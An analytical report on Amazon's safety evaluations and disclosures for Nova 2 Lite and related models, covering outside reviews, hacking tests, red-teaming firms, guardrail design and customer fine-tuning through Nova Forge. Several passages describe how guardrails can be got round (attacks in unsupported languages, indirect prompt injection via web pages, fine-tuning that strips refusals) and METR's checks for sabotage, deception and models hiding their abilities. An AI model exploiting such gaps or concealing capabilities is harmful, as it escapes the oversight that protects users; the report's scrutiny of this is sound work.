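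But a customer who read only the card would conclude that Amazon's tests had found nothing to worry about, and that conclusion has been wrong since January 2026 at the latest. AWS says that its service cards evolve, yet this one still contains the sentence and still applies to the release "current as of December 2, 2025". The card should at least mention the radiological finding and the safeguards that followed.

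Krishna and colleagues don't say whether Nemesys made the finding before or after Lite's release on 2 December, the date given on AWS's product page, *Nova 2 Lite*. If it came before, Amazon knew about the problem and left it out of both launch-day documents, though it may already have fixed it. If it came after, Amazon released the model before it had the full results, and customers used it for a time without the extra safeguards. Gupta and colleagues say their model was fixed "prior to broader deployment", which suggests that the finding came before the release but confirms it only if their model was Lite.

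### Hacking exercises by Amazon's staff

Amazon's human testers ran their part of the cyber evaluation on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise breaking into computer systems. They connected Lite to an agent on a machine with hacking tools and tested it on simulated company networks, cloud services and industrial systems. Some of the challenges were private, so the model could not have learned the solutions from the web.

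The testing had three phases. Lite first worked on its own, and where it failed, the testers gave it more context about the scenario. In the last phase, a person worked with it interactively. This phase is the most relevant to Amazon's threshold, which concerns what a moderately skilled person can do with the model's help. The testers also used a separate, isolated agent to see whether Lite could write malware that gets past modern defences.

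Krishna and colleagues report that Lite did not cross the threshold. Their one supporting figure is for cloud security, where they saw a "marginal improvement (within 10% of human baseline)", based on task complexity, attack efficiency and time saved. This probably means that people did less than 10% better with the model than without it. It could also mean that the model came within 10% of human performance, which would be far more worrying. They don't say how many people took part, how skilled they were, how many tasks Lite completed in each phase or how the malware tests turned out.

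In 2025 Amazon's security teams also asked Nova Premier to look for serious flaws in old, unpatched versions of open-source software. This tests fairly directly whether a model can find new vulnerabilities in real software, which is a central part of the threshold. Krishna and colleagues mention no such test for Lite. Challenges on a training platform are a weaker substitute, because someone has usually planted the flaws for people to find.

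Amazon doesn't name an outside reviewer for offensive cyber operations either. Hack The Box provided the test environment, but nothing suggests that it assessed the results. Yet Amazon concludes that "external audits validated" its finding that Lite does not materially help with such operations. Outsiders may have been involved, since AWS says it works with specialist firms and academics on cyber red teaming, but the service card includes no names or findings from that work.

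### What METR reviewed

Krishna and colleagues print METR's statement on Lite in full. METR believes the model "does not cross" Amazon's threshold for automated AI research. It based this mainly on transcripts from the RE-Bench tasks and scores on standard benchmarks, all of which Amazon supplied. METR doesn't mention running any tests of its own.

Amazon also gave METR information on whether the tests suffered from severe under-elicitation, meaning that they fell far short of bringing out the model's full ability, for instance because the testers gave it poor tools. It also told METR the longest time that could have passed between Amazon's first internal use of the model and its public release, which presumably matters because internal use carries its own risks. METR said the information made it more confident that Amazon's results do not "severely underestimate" the current risk. The results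 could still moderately underestimate it, but Lite did so poorly on the research tasks that a moderate error would be unlikely to change the verdict.

METR's conclusion is credible but narrow. Krishna and colleagues claim much more in their introduction, writing that outside reviewers agree that Lite, with its existing safeguards, is "safe for public release". METR's statement doesn't address weapons, hacking, Amazon's filters or whether to release the model. Nemesys's conclusion, as Amazon paraphrases it, concerns only the CBRN threshold. Together, the two reviews cover two of the three domains, and neither is a judgement that Lite is safe to release. Amazon may have reused the sentence in the introduction from the 2025 paper on Nova Premier, which contains an almost identical one.

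Amazon also overstated METR's findings on launch day, when it reported that assessments with METR had cleared "Nova 2" for deployment. Amazon says METR helped evaluate both Lite and Pro, but the statement it later published is only about Lite.

For Nova Premier, Amazon summarised METR's review in its own words but gave more detail about the work. According to Krishna and colleagues, METR rescored the model's submissions on six research tasks by hand and found that each one either didn't work or fell well short of the reference solution. METR also checked the records of Amazon's multi-agent simulations for signs of sabotage or deception and found none. But Amazon's filters were on during those trials, and METR recommended repeating some with the safeguards off to make sure the model wasn't hiding its abilities. Krishna and colleagues don't say whether Amazon did this for Lite, though the information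 on under-elicitation may have covered it.

### Red-teaming firms and guardrail testers

In the Nova 2 report, Amazon names seven outside companies that evaluated its models. ActiveFence and Innodata tested the models in the companies' areas of expertise. Chatterbox Labs, PRISM Eval, Enkrypt AI, Gray Swan and Aymara assessed how robust the guardrails are. Amazon gives none of their results and doesn't say which of the four models each company tested, so readers can learn very little from the list about how safe the models are.

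Chatterbox, now part of the software company Red Hat, has published some of what it learned. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, describes how a joint team from Amazon and Chatterbox tested successive versions of Nova 2 during training. Chatterbox's software ran inside Amazon's network. The people training the model received only general findings, and nobody at Amazon saw the test prompts. Withholding the prompts was sensible, because a model trained on them could do well on the tests without becoming any safer.

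They found that safety did not improve steadily. On one of Chatterbox's tests, attacks succeeded slightly less often against an intermediate version than against a later one that was better at programming. They attribute such setbacks partly to the need to avoid refusing harmless requests. The two latest versions resisted attacks about equally well on average but had different weak points. Attacks that combined several techniques could succeed more often than those that used only one. As the model's abilities changed, Chatterbox also had to update the program that judged its responses.

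These findings are useful to developers, but they don't show how safe the released models are. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, a companion case study by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, explains that the software keeps modifying a prompt until the model gives a harmful response or the variations run out. The case study claims this "guaranteed" that better results meant better protection in the real world. No fixed set of techniques can guarantee that, because attackers can invent others. The case study also calls Chatterbox's assessment independent, although Amazon staff were on the testing team and co-wrote both accounts.

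Enkrypt AI's *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models* covers ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Cohere and Mistral, but none from Amazon. Attacks succeeded between 18.9% and 84.3% of the time, depending on the model, which is too wide a range to predict how Nova 2 would perform.

Cisco's tests are stronger outside evidence about the guardrails because they allow comparison with rival models. But they measured how easily an attacker can get past a model's defences, not how much help the attacker would get afterwards.

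## What Amazon tells customers and regulators, including about customised models

People who build products on Nova 2 Lite are more likely to read its service card than the research papers. In the card, AWS gives test scores and a statement on CBRN weapons, and explains how the service handles a request, what its protections don't cover and which checks it leaves to customers. Amazon discloses much less about the safety of models that customers have retrained through Nova Forge. In the EU, Amazon must also publish a summary of its training data.

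### How Lite handles a request

Customers normally use Lite through Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that hosts the model. Each request goes through six steps:

1. The service receives the user's prompt.
2. A filter checks the prompt for safety and security problems.
3. If the customer has turned on web search, the service may add search results to the prompt.
4. The model writes a response.
5. A second filter checks the response.
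6. The service returns the response to the user.

If content triggers a filter, the user gets a message that the model can't respond. AWS says Lite will refuse, for example, requests for how to make a bomb, produce meth or harm animals.

The first filter runs before the web search, so it can't catch hostile instructions hidden in a web page, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. To guard against this, AWS has the model search an index inside AWS, not the open internet, and filters malicious content when it adds pages to the index and again when the model uses them. AWS gives no figures for how well this works. Customers whose agents read other outside material, such as incoming emails, have to set up their own filtering.

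Bedrock also runs fully automated checks for signs of abuse across customers' use of the model, and nobody at AWS reads the prompts or responses. This protects customers' confidentiality, but means the extra monitoring Amazon introduced after the radiological finding presumably relies on software alone. If Bedrock detects an apparent image of child sexual abuse, it blocks the request and may report it to the authorities.

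### Languages and hidden reasoning

Lite supports over 200 languages, but AWS intends its guardrails for only 15 of them, including English, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Simplified Chinese. This is probably the most important limit on the card. The guardrails may still catch some harmful requests in other languages, but AWS doesn't claim they do. An attacker can choose the language, so even a company that serves only English speakers could be exposed unless it blocks prompts in other languages. AWS advises customers who work outside the 15 languages to check responses for "performance and reliability", which understates the problem. AWS also doesn't break down Lite's safety scores by language.

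The other major limit is that customers can't see Lite's reasoning. When a customer turns on extended thinking, the service replaces the reasoning with [REDACTED], although the customer still pays for that reasoning. AWS warns that this could be a problem for customers who need to see the reasoning for debugging or audits. If Lite wrongly rejects an insurance claim, for example, the insurer can examine the prompt and the response but not the steps in between.

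AWS suggests that customers who want to understand the model's steps use chain-of-thought techniques, which generally means asking the model to set out its reasoning in the response. This can help, but the explanation may differ from the hidden reasoning, and customers can't compare the two. AWS doesn't explain why it hides the reasoning. Two plausible reasons are that reasoning can contain harmful details even when the final response doesn't, and that competitors could use it to train their own models.

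### What AWS leaves to customers

AWS calls safety a shared responsibility. It tests the general model, and customers test the applications they build with it, decide whether the results are good enough and add any further protections. AWS says Lite isn't designed to give specialised advice in fields such as medicine, law or finance. It tells customers to include human review, where appropriate, for sensitive uses such as decisions about someone's rights or access to essential services.

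This division is reasonable up to a point, because a bank knows far better than AWS what its chatbot will face. But AWS's guidance on how to test is inconsistent. AWS recommends Bedrock Model Evaluations on the service card for identifying safety risks, but its technical page for Lite lists model evaluation among the features that don't work with the model. One of the pages may be out of date, but a customer could easily plan its testing around a tool it can't use.

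AWS offers to cover customers, without a cap, against claims that the output of a generally available Nova model infringes someone's copyright or other intellectual property. The card contains no similar promise about harmful output.

### Fewer safety features for Sonic

AWS has given Nova 2 Sonic its own service card. AWS's *Nova Sonic* page referred customers of the first Sonic to a card shared with the text-producing models Micro, Lite and Pro. A separate card makes sense for a model that talks to callers in real time.

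AWS's technical page for Nova 2 Sonic lists abuse detection and Bedrock Guardrails as unsupported, though Nova 2 Lite supports both. Bedrock Guardrails is an optional product that lets customers add their own filters, for instance to block certain topics or remove personal data. It is separate from the protections inside the model, which Sonic may still have, since Amazon says it built the whole Nova 2 family with safety measures and guardrails.

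Sonic's customers still lack a second layer of defence that AWS recommends for agents built on Lite, and AWS has one fewer way to spot misuse. Customers could run call transcripts through other filtering software, but during a live call the software would have to act before the caller heard the response. The missing features matter more because Amazon also left Sonic out of its framework evaluations.

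### How Nova Forge changes a model

Nova Forge is for companies that want to build their own data into a model instead of supplying it in prompts. Customers need approval from the Nova team, according to AWS's *Nova Forge access and setup*. VentureBeat's *With Nova Forge, AWS gives companies a path to build foundation-class models* reported at launch that Lite was the only Nova 2 model customers could customise.

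A customer starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from a particular stage of its training. AWS's *Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a technical guide for Forge customers, lists three for Nova 2 Lite. The pre-trained checkpoint was trained on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words). The mid-trained checkpoint was also trained to handle long inputs. Only the final checkpoint was trained to follow instructions and given safety training, so a company that starts from either earlier one gets a model that Amazon hasn't yet trained to refuse anything.

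A model customised from the final checkpoint won't necessarily keep its refusals. Safety training adjusts a model's weights, and further training adjusts them again to fit the customer's examples. If none of those examples calls for a refusal, the new training doesn't reward the model for refusing. The model can lose its refusals even if the customer intends no harm.

Researchers call the general problem catastrophic forgetting. AWS News Feed's *Building specialized AI without sacrificing intelligence* (2026) summarises an experiment in which AWS trained Lite to sort customer feedback into 1,420 categories. When trained on only the customer's data, Lite's F1 score on the task rose by 17 points, but its accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 0.75 to 0.47. When Nova's own training data made up a quarter of the mix, MMLU accuracy fell only to 0.74 and the F1 score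 rose by 12 points.

This mixing of data is AWS's main remedy. AWS claims in its launch post, *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge*, that mixing helps preserve the model's "safety benefits" as well as its general skills. That is plausible if the mix includes enough safety examples, but the experiment measured knowledge, not refusals. A customer might also skip mixing, because in the experiment it lowered the score by five points on the task the customer cared about.

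AWS's advice could lead customers to weaken the protections. It tells those who care only about their own task to train the final checkpoint without mixing in Nova data, so they add no safety examples. It advises those who also want good general performance to mix in Nova data but start from a checkpoint that precedes safety training, so they have to train the refusals from scratch. AWS explains this advice in terms of performance and doesn't discuss the effect on safety.

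The guide's sample settings include few safety examples. In the text recipe for Nova 2, half the data comes from the customer, and responsible AI makes up 1.5% of Nova's half, or 0.75% of the total. The sample recipe for training on images and video has no responsible-AI category, though its "text" category may include some safety examples. In the equivalent recipe for Nova 1, responsible AI makes up 3% of Nova's share. These are only samples, and a small share may be enough to keep a model's refusals intact, but AWS has published no evidence that it is.

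### The responsible AI toolkit

AWS lists three parts of the toolkit that comes with Forge:

- Training data. This is the responsible-AI category in the data mix.
- Evaluations. Customers can run benchmark tasks that test whether their model detects and rejects harmful, inappropriate or incorrect content, then compare it with the original.
- Runtime controls. By default, Nova's filters moderate the customised model's responses.

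The runtime controls matter most, because they may still block a harmful response after the customised model has lost its trained refusals. However, their effectiveness depends on the filters, and the model itself no longer reliably refuses harmful requests.

AWS oversells how far Nova 2 customers can adjust these protections. In November 2026, its product page, *Amazon Nova Forge*, still invited them to "configure the safety and content moderation settings" of their model. But according to the technical guide, only approved customers can adjust these settings, and only for the first-generation Lite and Pro. The restriction is probably good for safety, because it leaves Nova 2's default filters in place.

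AWS's *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* lists four categories of settings: safety, sensitive content, fairness and security. An approved customer can allow content in the security category alone, in the other three together, or in all four. For example, a cybersecurity firm might need a model that discusses malware. AWS says customers can't turn off some controls, including those that protect children and privacy. It doesn't say whether these controls also include blocks on CBRN weapons, even though the adjustable safety category covers weapons. Amazon should clarify this before it extends the settings to Nova 2.

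AWS may also use classifiers to look for harmful content and patterns of misuse after customers deploy the models on SageMaker, its platform for training and running models. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, it can ask a customer to explain a suspected violation, and suspend the customer's access if they don't respond or won't comply. This may stop ongoing abuse, but customers can't use it to check whether a model is safe before launch.

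### Who tests a customised model

AWS makes customers responsible for testing any model they customise and for adding suitable guardrails. It acknowledges that customisation can affect safety and fairness, but says it uses "a robust adaptation method" that minimises changes to the built-in protections. AWS doesn't describe the method or publish evidence that it works. The method can't preserve safety training that a model never had, so it offers little reassurance about the earlier checkpoints.

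AWS warns that some of the service card doesn't apply to customised models, but doesn't say which parts. A customer therefore can't assume that the card's safety scores, or Amazon's conclusions about weapons and hacking, apply to its customised version of Lite.

Amazon does not appear to have published any safety results for models built with Forge. The customers it quotes on the product page report gains in performance. Nimbus Therapeutics, a drug company, says its customised Lite beats larger general models by 20–50% at predicting the properties of molecules, and the company is now working on generating new ones. This work is legitimate and potentially valuable, but it also shows that customers can make Lite considerably better at chemistry, one of the fields in which Amazon tested the original model for danger.

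Amazon hasn't explained how its framework applies to models that customers have trained, or whether such training counts as a major update that requires re-evaluation. The Nova 2 report doesn't discuss Forge. Krishna and colleagues treat their results for Lite as a guide to Nova Act, but that reasoning is weaker for a model that an outside company has trained on data Amazon may never have examined.

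Few customers could fill this gap themselves, because a company can't realistically recruit hundreds of people to test whether its model helps them plan a radiological attack. The toolkit does help customers check whether their models still refuse ordinary harmful requests. Amazon could run its framework tests on a few representative customised models, including one trained from an early checkpoint, and publish the results.

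### The EU summary of training data

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The summary must follow an official template, which covers public datasets, private data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. It is mainly meant to help people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights, and it contains little information about how a model behaves.

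The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. On 4 August 2026, it gave Amazon's summary for Nova 2 Lite a C+ for both transparency (71.93%) and usefulness (62.3%). AIAL scores each section on six measures. Four of them (clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness) appear to make up the transparency score, and the other two (accessibility and comprehensibility) the usefulness score.

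| Section of the summary | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| The document as a whole | 88.46% | 84.21% |
| General information | 82.19% | 100% |
| Public data sources | 51.46% | 44.44% |
| Private data sources | 78.23% | 100% |
| Scraped data | 76.76% | 39.76% |
| User data | 45.45% | 50% |
| Synthetic and other data | 78.18% | 58.62% |
| Data processing | 80% | 78.57% |

Amazon followed most of the template's structure but didn't itemise the large public datasets it used, and AIAL found its general descriptions of data too vague. The summary was weakest on where the data came from, which is what copyright holders most need to know. The data-processing section scored well overall but only 16.67% for completeness. That section covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, so it is the most relevant to safety.

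Amazon last updated the summary on 27 July 2026. AIAL found it in the service card, which had not included it in May. Amazon may have published an earlier version elsewhere. If it didn't, the summary was more than seven months late, because the requirement already applied to new models when Lite came out in December 2025.

AIAL also has an entry called "Amazon Nova 2", for which it found no summary and gave no scores. This looks like a duplicate of the Lite entry, because both list the same web address and publication date, so it isn't good evidence that Amazon failed to publish a summary for another model. It is still fair to ask whether Sonic has a summary, since AWS offers that model from its Stockholm data centres.

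### Other disclosures about training data

The *Amazon Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), assessed Nova Premier, so its scores don't apply to Nova 2. It gave Amazon points on only three of the 20 indicators about training data. Amazon didn't name its main public datasets or disclose how much data it used. AIAL's later criticism of the Lite summary suggests Amazon remains reluctant to identify its sources.

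According to the Stanford report, Amazon doesn't train on prompts sent through Bedrock, but it may use conversations on nova.amazon.com, its public website for trying the models, to develop its AI. A business that tests confidential material on the website would not get the protection it has on Bedrock.

AWS's *Generative AI Development Disclosure* adds almost nothing about Nova 2. It covers all of AWS's generative AI services and uses Nova Premier as its example of safety testing. AWS says there that its datasets range from "thousands to trillions of data points", which is too broad for a customer to learn anything about a particular model.
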